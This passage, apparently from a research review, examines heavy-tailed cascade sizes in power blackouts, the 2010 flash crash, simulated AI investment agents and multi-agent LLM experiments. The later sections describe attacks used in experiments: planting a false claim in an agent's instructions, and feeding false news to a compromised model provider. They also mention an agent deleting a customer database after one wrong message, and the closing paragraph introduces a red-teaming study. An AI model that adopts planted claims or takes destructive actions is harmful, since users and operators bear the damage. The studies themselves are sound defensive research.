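The larger blackouts are about 25 times rarer than the smaller ones, but each costs 89 times as much, so their total cost is more than three times as high. If cost were proportional to size, the two totals would be about equal. Blackouts of 10,000 MW occur about once in 11 years. If frequency fell exponentially with size, at the rate it falls between 500 and 1,000 MW, they would occur less than once in 30,000 years.

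These results depend heavily on the largest event. In Carreras and colleagues' comparison, blackouts above 1,000 MW carry about 12 times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW. When they added one hypothetical collapse of the whole Western grid to the 22 years of data, the ratio rose to 55. Averages are unreliable for the same reason. The mean size of Western blackouts above 100 MW is about 1,500 MW, but the average from a single year has only a 15% chance of falling within 500 MW of that figure. With ten years of data, the chance is only slightly better than even.

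### Storms, memory and the branching ratio

Storms could produce a heavy tail in blackout sizes without any cascade, because the high winds of a single storm can bring down 50 lines directly. NERC's list classed 212 of the 427 blackouts up to 1998 as weather-related. When Carreras and colleagues removed these, the distribution of sizes stayed the same within the accuracy of the calculation. So storms alone do not explain the tail, although this doesn't prove that the other 215 blackouts were cascades.

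The 2004 paper also looked for signs of self-organization. If blackouts prompt upgrades, as in the OPA model, each blackout should affect the size and timing of later ones for years. The Hurst exponent measures this kind of memory. It is 0.5 for a series with no memory and higher if bad periods tend to follow bad periods. In the 2004 paper it was close to 0.6 on every measure, similar to that of a simulated sandpile. In the longer record it was still about 0.6 for the East, but for the West it was 0.46 or 0.53, depending on the measure, which is little or no evidence of memory.

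Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, questioned the sandpile explanation altogether. They found that the number of blackouts varied with the season and that long waits between blackouts were more common than they would be if blackouts occurred randomly at a constant rate. Carreras and colleagues replied in 2016 that the waits fit well with blackouts occurring randomly at a rate that changes slowly over the years, and that waiting times reflect what triggers blackouts rather than how the grid responds. Their reply answers the objection but provides no further evidence for self-organization.

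The branching ratio, λ, would be more direct evidence, and Carreras and colleagues say that one year of line outages from a large utility is enough to estimate the average spread of failures. The average converges quickly because the spread, unlike blackout size, has no heavy tail. But an outage log records when each outage happened, not what triggered it. Suppose a utility logs 1,000 line outages in a year. An analyst who treats outages less than an hour apart as one cascade might find 700 cascades. The other 300 outages then count as triggered, so λ is 300/1,000, or 0.3. With a ten-minute limit, there might be 850 cascades, and λ would be 0.15. In a storm, lines that fail independently within the hour also count as triggered, which raises the estimate.

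A yearly average of λ also hides the days when large cascades are more likely. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (2018) found that the tail exponent of outages changes with the load on the grid, with steeper tails at night and in winter than by day and in summer. If λ were 0.3 all year, the cutoff would be about two failures and large cascades would hardly ever happen. With a yearly average of 0.3, they would have to come from hours when λ is much higher. A mixture of subcritical cascades can give a tail exponent of 2, which is closer to most of the North American figures than the 1.5 of a grid always at the critical point. The comparison is loose, because the theory describes the number of failed parts and the records are in megawatts or customers.

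### Did the exponent give warning in Texas?

If the exponent changes with the state of the grid, a falling exponent might be an early sign of large blackouts. Salvaña and Tangonan (2025), in *Predicting Power Grid Failures Using Self-Organized Criticality*, claim that it fell before the February 2021 winter storm, which left about 4.5 million Texas customers without power at the peak. They used a federal data set that records the number of customers without power in each county every 15 minutes. For each 180-day window from 2014 to 2022, they counted how often each outage size occurred and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of size and frequency. The exponent fell from 1.45 in 2018 to 0.95 in 2020 and 0.62 in 2021. They call an exponent below one supercritical and say the signal came 6 to 12 months before the crisis.

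The threshold of one rests on Salvaña and Tangonan's mistaken argument that the average outage becomes infinite when the exponent falls below one. For the density they use, this happens below two, and all their exponents, which range from about 0.6 to 1.6, are below two. At one or below, a power law without a cutoff is not a probability distribution, because its total probability is infinite. The critical point of a branching process has an exponent of 1.5, not one.

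Clauset and colleagues showed that fitting a line to logarithms in this way can give badly wrong exponents. In blackout data, two large outages rarely affect exactly the same number of customers, so most large sizes occur once, and the logarithm of one is zero. A long row of zeros flattens the line, so a period with more large outages can have a lower exponent even if the shape of the tail is unchanged.

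The warning is also doubtful. The exponent fell below one several times between 2014 and 2022, and Salvaña and Tangonan do not count how many of these falls were false alarms. They chose the threshold and judged it on the same data, and did not test it on another state or a later period. Any window that ended after the storm also included the storm, so a low value in 2021 may be partly a result of the crisis. The study shows that the mix of outage sizes in Texas changed over time, but not that anyone could have used the change to predict the crisis, for which a forecast of extreme cold would have been more useful.

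### The Iberian blackout, second by second

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely, affecting more than 50 million people. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

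Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the source and the grid's coils and wires without doing useful work. Coils absorb it and lower the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. It cannot travel far, so each region needs its own equipment to absorb it. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) notes that the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were, had few of the conventional power stations that could adjust to voltage changes. Spanish rules required the wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage.

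From 12:03 the grid had two bouts of oscillation, in which voltage and power swung up and down for a few minutes. Operators calmed them by reconnecting lines and cutting exports to France. Both steps reduced the current in each line, which raised the voltage. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors (large coils) when the voltage was low. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a trade-press account of the full report, describes what happened next.

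| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise, and large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
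| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

Each plant that disconnected raised the voltage, because the lines carried less power and the plant stopped absorbing reactive power. The higher voltage then pushed other plants over their limits.

### A chain of overloads or a failure of shared control?

The Iberian blackout was a cascade that spread through voltage, not through a chain of overloads. The Spanish lines were lightly loaded. Many plants responded to the voltage at once, so the failures did not have to pass from neighbour to neighbour along the network.

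So many plants were vulnerable because they shared a flaw. Spain allowed its 400 kV lines to run at up to 435 kV, against 420 kV in the harmonized European range, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, and some were set to disconnect at lower voltages. The fixed-proportion rule applied to renewable plants across the country, and several large conventional generators supplied less voltage control than the rules required. In terms of the CASCADE model, the regulations had placed many parts close to their limits, which left the grid fragile when the cascade began.

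The three main losses of generation grew successively larger, as one would expect with a branching ratio above one, though three steps are too few to estimate a ratio. The voltage was also already rising before the first loss, so some of the later plants might have disconnected even without the earlier losses.

At 12:32 only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was in use, and engineers had to connect the rest by hand. Nobody had time to intervene, because only 19 seconds passed between the loss of the transformer and the losses near Badajoz. Automatic schemes disconnected customers as designed, but they were meant for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. According to the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of equipment to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade.

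The blackout's final size depended on where the grid could split. The lines to France disconnected, and the rest of Europe was barely affected. If the voltage had stopped rising after the first transformer failed, the event would probably not have counted as a blackout. Once Spain and Portugal had lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, a partial blackout was no longer likely. This resembles a supercritical cascade, though a single event cannot show that there is a gap between small and large blackout sizes.

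Smaller failures of the same kind had happened before. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, found that the Spanish grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits and that high voltage had often disconnected both power plants and customers. Few of these incidents would have met a threshold like NERC's, so a blackout record that used one would have left out the most relevant warnings. The panel now recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator, even when no customer loses power.

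## What do the 2010 flash crash and later market breaks show?

Electronic markets can fail faster than power grids. Exchanges record every trade, so investigators can follow a market cascade almost contract by contract. The best-known case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post, reprints the summary of the joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. Share indices were already down more than 4% from the previous day's close when they fell another 5–6% in minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Many of the nearly 8,000 securities traded that day made similar moves.

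### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Investors were already nervous about the debt crisis in Greece. At 2:32 p.m. an asset manager, which Mother Jones (2010) names as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The account of the last seconds before the halt comes from a submission to the SEC and from testimony by CME Group, the exchange's owner.

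| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | Prices fall steeply |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini loses 12.75 points, about 1.2%, in half a second, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price goes on to rise by more than 40 points |
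| 2:51 | The selling program ends |

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold a position for long. As other buyers withdrew, these firms passed the same contracts among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) cites the regulators' finding that sudden price changes triggered risk limits at most other firms, which then automatically stopped trading.

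The hot-potato trading mattered because the selling program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. Suppose the program sold one contract and fast traders resold it ten times within the minute. Volume would rise by 11, and 9% of 11 is about one, so the program would sell another contract in the next minute. The branching ratio would be about one, although no new long-term buyer had appeared. The program stopped at 75,000 contracts, so this loop affected only how fast it sold. *Self-organised criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) describes how the high volume also misled other slow traders, who took it as a sign that they could sell easily.

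The trouble spread to other markets through arbitrage, in which traders buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive. When E-minis became cheap, arbitrageurs bought them and sold the matching shares. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the crash had "no one culprit".

Shares had no coordinated pause like the one in futures. Some sell orders met stub quotes, which are orders to buy at a token price, such as a penny, that nobody expects to pay. Regulators counted more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m. These were the day's most extreme events by price, but the exchanges cancelled the trades, which reversed most of the losses from them. CME Group (2010) later called for uniform rules, set in advance, on which trades to cancel.

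### What the fast traders caused

Kirilenko and colleagues published the most detailed study of the high-frequency traders in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017. Their data identified the market participants, as *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) notes. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) likewise concludes that these traders did not start the crash, but that their "hot-potato" volume, created by rapidly buying and reselling contracts among themselves, contributed to it.

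The flash crash happened partly because fast traders behaved as usual. They sell what they buy within seconds, so they pass on a large sale rather than absorb it, and a program that was not designed with them in mind responded badly to their normal trading. The crash did not require any program to malfunction, and in this respect it fits Perrow's idea of a system accident better than Bhopal or Chernobyl do.

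### Crashes too fast for people

If the flash crash was one point on a continuous range, there should be many smaller events like it. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched for them in the prices of individual US stocks from 2006 to 2011 (first released in 2012 as *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, published in 2013). They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when a price rose in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, more than ten per trading day. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000.

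The researchers then fitted a power law to the sizes of all events that lasted longer than some minimum time. The fit was very good for a minimum of one second, but it broke down when they lowered the minimum to about 950 milliseconds for spikes and 650 for crashes. They attribute this to human reaction times, since a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate. They argue that only machines set prices at speeds beyond human reaction.

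Johnson and colleagues use a model of crowding to explain why the power law fails. Traders in the model choose among a limited number of strategies, each based on the last few price movements. Programs that must act in milliseconds can use only simple strategies, so many of them end up with the same one. With 1,000 traders and 16 possible strategies, the typical imbalance between buyers and sellers is 144 or more by their formula, against about 32 if the traders decided independently. Large moves become common, and moves of some intermediate sizes are missing. The traders move together because they follow the same rule, so this resembles a common-cause failure more than a cascade.

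The evidence for a change at human speed is weaker than it looks. Few of the 18,520 events lasted more than a second, and a goodness-of-fit test on a small sample seldom rejects even a wrong power law. Johnson and colleagues report that other statistical measures also show the transition, which strengthens the case, but the power law they support covers only events between 1 and 1.5 seconds long. Crowding also has a rival explanation, since *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* attributes these events to market regulation. Johnson and colleagues argue that a rule restricting only selling cannot be the cause, because spikes are as common as crashes. Their argument does not exclude a rule that affects both buying and selling.

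We can't tell from these data whether the May crash belongs on the same curve. Each of the 18,520 events involved one stock for about a second, while the flash crash involved thousands of securities for many minutes. Measured by percentage loss, the crash's 5–6% fall is not far from the small events, but measured by the number of securities affected, it was thousands of times larger. Any gap between the small events and the crash would appear at sizes such as 50 or 500 stocks breaking together, and a count of single-stock events does not show how often that happened.

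### Does each price change trigger the next?

The branching ratio offers another way to ask how close a market is to large cascades. To estimate it, researchers use the Hawkes model, a branching process spread out over time that seismologists also use for aftershocks. Each price change temporarily raises the chance of another. In the simplest version, the expected number of price changes per second at time t is

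μ + Σ λβe^(−β(t − t_i))

Here μ is the rate of changes caused by outside news, and the sum runs over all earlier changes, at times t_i. Each change adds λβ to the rate, and this addition decays at rate β. Each change therefore directly triggers λ further changes on average, which makes λ the branching ratio. λ is also the share of all price changes triggered by earlier ones, because cascades average 1/(1 − λ) changes and news directly causes only the first.

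In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), Filimonov and Sornette fitted this model to about 24 million changes in the E-mini's mid-price (halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell), using separate windows of 10 to 30 minutes. As automated trading grew, the branching ratio rose from about 0.3 between 1998 and early 2000 to 0.7–0.8 from 2007. To check that they were not just measuring busier markets, they scattered each day's price changes at random over the day, and the high values disappeared.

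They also compared two market falls of similar size in 2010. On 27 April, after a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, the ratio stayed in its normal range. On 6 May it rose from about 0.72 to 0.95, so each piece of news led to about 20 price changes on average instead of fewer than four. The estimated ratio was already unusually high at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the selling program began.

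That makes it a possible early warning, but two events are far too few to show that it is reliable. Filimonov and Sornette called the value at 2:30 abnormal because it exceeded a level that 95% of values stay below. They start a new window every five minutes, about 80 a day, so around four windows on an ordinary day would also exceed such a level. They do not report how often a high value was followed by an uneventful afternoon.

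In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud disagreed about the trend. They let the influence of a price change fade slowly, as a power law of time, and fitted two months of data at once. With this method, the branching ratio stayed close to one from 1998 to 2011. By this account, the market was near the critical point throughout this period, and automation only made its reactions faster.

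To explain the conflicting result, Hardiman and colleagues simulated markets with a true ratio of exactly one, in which reactions became faster each year. They analysed these with Filimonov and Sornette's method and found a ratio well below one that rose steadily. The method's half-hour windows miss reactions that take longer than that, and these slow reactions were more important in 1998.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that an estimated ratio near one can be an artefact. Outliers, the assumed shape of the decay in each event's influence, and changes in market conditions can all push the estimate up. In one test, they combined stretches of data that had different average event rates but in which no event triggered another. The true ratio was zero, but the estimate was close to one.

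*Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) introduces a simpler estimator that needs only the number of events in each of many long windows. In this approximation, λ is about 1 minus the square root of the mean divided by the variance. If events occur independently at a constant rate, the mean equals the variance and the estimate is zero. Suppose instead that half the windows are quiet, averaging 10 events, and half are busy, averaging 190, and that no event triggers another. The overall mean is 100 and the variance is about 8,200, so the estimate is 0.89. A high estimate can therefore come from busy periods as well as from chain reactions, just as a burst of failures in a utility's log can come from a storm as well as from a cascade.

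The dispute is partly about which reactions to count. For a crash that lasts minutes, a ratio for reactions within minutes is more useful, and Filimonov and Sornette's estimates of 0.7 to 0.8 put ordinary trading well below the critical point. Both sides count price changes of any size, up or down, so neither side's ratio directly measures the size of crashes. A ratio of one would give bursts of activity the power law of a critical branching process, but a long burst can leave the price where it started.

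### Halts as a cutoff

The five-second pause on 6 May worked by interrupting a chain in which one trade triggered the next. In the half second before it, sales of 1,100 contracts had pushed the price down 12.75 points. Stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, caused the last 6 points of that fall in five milliseconds, too fast for any person to react. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell had widened from 0.25 to 6.5 points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and when the market reopened the gap was back to 0.25.

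A trading halt can produce a cutoff in the distribution of market falls. Suppose that, without halts, 1,000 falls of at least 1% follow a power law with an exponent of 2. Then about 143 reach 7%, and 71 reach 14%. If the exchange halts trading at 7% and only one fall in ten continues afterwards, about 129 falls end at 7%, 14 go further, and seven reach 14%. Falls now cluster at the threshold, and a tenth as many as before go beyond it. A statistician who did not know about the halt rule might mistake this pattern for a property of the market.

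The size of the reduction depends on why prices are falling. When buyers are scarce, as on 6 May, a pause gives them time to return. A pause doesn't change bad news, so a fall like that of 27 April might resume afterwards. We also can't tell from one successful halt how often halts work, because the fall might have ended soon anyway.

Halts in one market can leave others exposed. In May 2010 CME Group recommended coordinated circuit breakers for individual stocks to prevent "waterfall" declines like those in 3M, Procter & Gamble and Accenture. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes the exchange's current system, which pauses options trading when it pauses the related futures and resumes it a few seconds after the futures.

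### A simulated market of AI advisers

AI agents could connect many more investors in this way. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which agents built on a few language models manage ordinary clients' savings. The agents can move together for two main reasons. They may share opinions because they run on the same or similar models, and they may share automatic rules, such as selling when prices become volatile or when a client has lost 15%.

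When agents share opinions, they make far fewer independent decisions. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in an agent's views comes from its client's circumstances and 60% from the model. Of the model's part, 48% is common to all models, an estimate from earlier work on correlated trading by language models, and the rest is specific to each provider's model. At September 2026 market shares, where one provider has 80.5% of chatbot use, two random clients share a provider about two-thirds of the time. The correlation between their agents' views is therefore 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or about 0.49. However many clients there are, the group behaves like 1/0.49, or about two, independent investors. If every client used a different provider, it would behave like 3.5.

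Kohli used price movements of 20 large US stocks from 1990 to 2022 and set the agents to turn over their portfolios about once a year, close to the household rate. Price changes are proportional to the square root of the agents' net trading, so four times the selling moves the price twice as far. The main measure, "synchronized liquidation at risk", is the agent-caused five-day fall in the index that is exceeded 1% of the time. It is 0.6% when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.4% at 5% and 2.2% at 15%. Agents that check risk daily and trade immediately cause a fall 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as automated advisers do when they have the same opinions but review each client monthly. Overall volatility barely changes, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the risk.

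Surprisingly, the concentration of model providers does not raise this measure. An agent that likes one stock usually sells another to buy it, so shared opinions crowd investors into the same stocks, while shared selling rules make them leave the market. Concentration does matter when a provider's model is compromised. Feeding false bad news to a provider with 80% of the agents lowered the index by about 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the provider was one of ten equal ones.

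The remedies that worked changed the rules, not the models.

| Remedy | Change in the 1-in-100 fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | none measurable |
| More weight on each client's circumstances | +3% to +6% |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| A limit on the agents' daily trading once it passes a threshold | −35% |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% |
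| The last three together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. Varying the settings helped most against rules triggered by volatility, and slower trading helped most against rules triggered by losses. Kohli also replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market. Without agents, the market fell 39.7% in total. Agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the remedies in place. In a replay of 2008, the agents made the low point slightly shallower because they sold early and had begun buying back before the market reached it.

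The feedback in Kohli's model has the same mathematics as a subcritical cascade, except that the ratio, κ, compares the sizes of successive price falls instead of counting failures. Even when agents controlled 20% of the market, all of them followed the selling rules, and prices were more sensitive to large sales than in the main version, the estimated κ was only 0.06. But the model stops the agents from pushing the index down by more than 7% in a day and caps their trading at a day's normal volume, so its cutoff is an assumption. It does not show what the tail would look like without these limits.

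The study is a simulation by a single researcher. Its agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. It also leaves out traders who anticipate the agents' sales, and such traders could make a crash milder or worse. The finding that varied rules matter more than varied models therefore depends on how the rules are built into the simulation, and nobody has tested it on real trades by AI advisers.

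### What central banks and regulators know

Research at the European Central Bank suggests that the type of AI also matters. A May 2026 ECB bulletin describes simulated investors that decide whether to withdraw money from a fund or stay invested and risk losing everything if the fund's assets default. One type learned by trial and error from its own gains and losses. Each default during training made staying look worse, and these algorithms ended up withdrawing too often and all at once, which left them worse off. Nobody planned these mass withdrawals, and they could leave a gap in size between ordinary outflows and a run on the fund.

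Language-model investors did not learn from losses in this way, and defaults did not change their behaviour. They reasoned to different beliefs about what others would do, which made them less predictable but also less likely to run at the same time. This is some evidence against assuming that agents built on similar models always act alike, though the experiment involved only one kind of decision and differed greatly from a live market.

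Regulators have little information on real AI trading. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, said in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI, according to the blog post *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*. A 2026 FSB letter warned that many jurisdictions lack procedures for managing the most advanced AI models, according to Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*.

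One of the indicators the FSB proposed in 2025 is the concentration of widely used models. In Kohli's simulations, concentration did not help predict market-wide selling across 80 test economies. An index based on the agents' combined trading, the volatility of public prices and the market's sensitivity to large orders explained about 56% of the variation in selling. Because the combined trading is a sum, companies could report it jointly without disclosing any client's trades, but no regulator collects it yet.

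## What sizes of cascade do interacting AI agents produce in experiments?

Researchers can run the same group of AI agents thousands of times and log every message, but they can't rerun a blackout or a market crash. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) measured the sizes of cascades in about 98,000 runs with groups of 8 to 512 agents.

### Cascades of work

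All the agents in a run used the same language model. In the main experiment, this was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agents worked on tasks from four benchmarks, standard sets of test problems in areas such as coding and planning. They were connected in one of seven layouts, ranging from a chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next, to a fully connected group, in which every agent can reach every other. Each run lasted 20 steps, and larger groups received more tasks so that most agents had something to do.

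A cascade in this study starts with a claim, such as a proposed solution, that does not build on any earlier claim. It includes everything that agents do in response. Suppose one agent proposes a plan, a second revises it and a third contradicts it. If a fourth agent then revises the revision and a fifth merges the last three claims into one answer, the cascade has a size of five.

Venkatesh and Cui fitted a power law with an exponential cutoff to whole cascades and to four kinds of activity within them.

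| What they counted | Tail exponent | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| All events in a cascade | 2.22 | 1,320 |
| Subtasks that follow from one delegation | 2.28 | 118 |
| Agents that contradict the same claim | 2.16 | 83 |
| Successive revisions of one claim | 2.41 | 74 |
| Claims that one agent merges at once | 2.71 | 33 |

The fit covers only the whole cascades with eight or more events, which were about 30% of the total. Below the cutoff, an exponent of 2.22 means that cascades of at least a given size become about 17 times rarer when that size increases tenfold, compared with about three times rarer in a critical branching process.

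Size here means the amount of coordination, not harm. A productive argument among a hundred agents counts as a large cascade, and one agent deleting a customer database after a single wrong message counts as a tiny one. Still, groups in the study succeeded most often at moderate levels of coordination, and 68% of runs in the most intense range failed. The failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges. When Venkatesh and Cui made agents merge their claims once too many had piled up, success rates rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the task and layout. But a failed task counts as one failure whether it followed ten events or a thousand, so these results don't show how harm is distributed.

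### Is the group at its critical point?

Venkatesh and Cui explain the heavy tail with a branching process in which λ is the average number of new claims that each selected claim generates. They conclude that groups of agents operate near criticality. They never estimate λ, though their logs record which earlier claims each new claim builds on.

The exponent is not evidence for a critical point either. A critical branching process predicts 1.5, and *Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reports about that value for a simulated population of simple learning agents. A mixture of subcritical cascades can give an exponent of 2, which is closer to the measured value, as it was for blackouts. The data are a mixture, since they combine small and large groups, sparse and dense layouts, and easy and hard tasks.

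The paper also proposes a rich-get-richer mechanism, in which agents are more likely to pick up a claim that has already attracted more activity. In its measurements, a claim with ten times as much activity is only about 1.4 times as likely to attract more, and an advantage that small does not produce a power law by itself.

### Problems with the fit

The paper is a preprint, and several of its figures are inconsistent. Venkatesh and Cui write that the exponents lie between 2 and 3 in every setting, but in their breakdown by activity, task and layout, the 64 exponents range from 1.82 to 3.07, and five fall outside the stated limits. That discrepancy is small, but the breakdown is also suspiciously regular. The exponent for a star layout, in which everything passes through a central agent, is exactly 0.16 below the exponent for a chain in all 16 comparisons. The exponent for question answering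 is exactly 0.18 above the one for coding in all 16. Separate fits to noisy data would scatter, since the margin of error is ±0.04 even for delegation across all conditions, and each of the 64 values rests on a fraction of the data. The breakdown deserves little weight until someone reproduces these fits.

The fitted cutoff also doesn't match the largest cascades. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper reports a cutoff of 57 events and a largest cascade of 1,320. With that cutoff and an exponent of 2.22, the largest of the 123,400 cascades in the fit should have had about 320 events, and the chance of one with 1,320 would be around one in a billion. The paper also reports 1,203 different sizes among these cascades, while the fitted curve would produce about 200. Pooling could explain part of the mismatch, because the many small cascades determine the fit while the few largest come from big groups.

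The fitted curve for whole cascades differs from the observed one by up to 3.5 percentage points. With so many cascades, the largest gap for a correct curve would typically be about a quarter of a point, so this curve would probably fail the goodness-of-fit test that Clauset and colleagues recommend. The number of cascades is uncertain, since one table lists 411,300 and another about 170,000.

The study supports the conclusion that most chains of work among these agents are short and a few are hundreds of times longer. It does not establish the exponent, the form of the curve or that the groups are near a critical point. The 20-step limit also limits cascade size. If each agent acts once per step, a group of eight cannot produce a cascade of more than 160 events.

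### Planting one false claim

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how a planted error spreads among agents in six widely used multi-agent software frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the instructions of the agent that starts the work, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work.

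How far a false claim spread depended as much on where it started as on the claim itself. In two star-shaped frameworks, a false claim that started with the central agent reached every agent. One that started with a worker reached only 10% to 16% of agents on average, because it could spread further only if the central agent accepted it. If mistakes started with random agents in such a group, most would stay with the worker who made them and a few would reach every agent, leaving a gap between small and large cascades.

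Xie and colleagues also fitted a model of the spread, in which agents adopt the claim from those they listen to at one rate and drop it at another. The claim spreads if the adoption rate, multiplied by a measure of how densely the agents are connected, exceeds the drop rate. In their fits, an agent had a 37% to 92% chance per round of adopting the claim from another agent that held it, and at most a 2.5% chance of dropping it. Rates like these would be expected to produce near-total spread. They tested one kind of error in a favourable position and reported averages, so their results cannot show how cascade sizes would vary across the errors that agents make on their own.

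Some agents weaken an error and others strengthen it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran the same questions with and without a planted error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. They combined these measurements along the path that messages take to predict how much the final answer would change. Across different models, layouts and kinds of error, the predicted ranking of vulnerability had a correlation of 0.84 with the observed one, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit that ignored the intermediate steps. This suggests that engineers could estimate how a group amplifies errors from tests of its members, though only after they have seen the members working in that group. The groups only answered questions and could not take actions.

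Other experiments lack the data needed to estimate a size distribution. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five steps between the original error and the visible symptom. It followed only failed runs, so it did not count the errors that died out, and a branching ratio can't be calculated without that count. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) planted false facts and tracked whether agents corrected or amplified them, but its 500 baseline runs used chains of two or three agents, which are too short to produce a tail of large cascades.

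Two results suggest that agents will not always follow the simple branching model. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent's chance of adopting a claim rose slowly, then steeply, as more of its neighbours held it. This resembles the rule in Lin and colleagues' complex contagion model, which produced a separate group of system-wide failures. The simulated populations also switched abruptly between limited and wide spread, and removing an established belief was harder than preventing it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a few agents did most of the spreading. As with aftershocks, this can produce a heavy tail of cascade sizes even at a low branching ratio.

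### Following the crowd

Agents can also influence each other without passing on an error. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. The new study used 168,480 agents in 13 populations, with a different language model for each population. Every agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

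Each population had 17 separate worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents chose without knowing what others had recommended. In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents each saw how many recommendations every song had so far. In the other eight, which had strong influence, the most popular songs also appeared at the top of the list.

The independent world shows which songs a model prefers without social influence. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far recommendations in the other worlds departed from those preferences. On average, the agents' recommendations departed about nine times as far as people's did in the original experiment under weak influence, and about four times as far under strong influence. The choices of the first 30 agents usually predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent world did. Under strong influence, this was true for all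 13 models.

People also corrected themselves more reliably than agents. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with influence, later choices matched the independent ranking better than earlier ones. Some of the agents' worlds moved closer to that ranking and others moved further away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The agents might still have corrected themselves in a longer run.

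More capable models herded less. The correlation between a model's score on a common ability index and its departure from independent choices was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where it was borderline statistically significant. GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, departed more than eight times as far. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks, but warn that harder tasks, direct conversation and rewards for agreement could reverse the trend.

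The comparison with people is rough. People listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and gave recommendations, so part of the difference may come from the task. Each agent population also consisted of a single model, which probably makes herding easier than in a mixed group.

The experiment measures herding, not a distribution of cascade sizes, because every influence world had the same number of agents, every agent acted regardless of what the others did, and each condition had only eight worlds. It shows that identical groups with identical songs can reach very different outcomes because of a few early choices. If a group of agents were choosing suppliers or software instead of songs, an early mistake could have large consequences in one run and none in the next.

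### Agents with real tools

Agents that can run programs and send messages can turn a small misunderstanding into a lasting change. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, long-term memory and control of their own virtual computers. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

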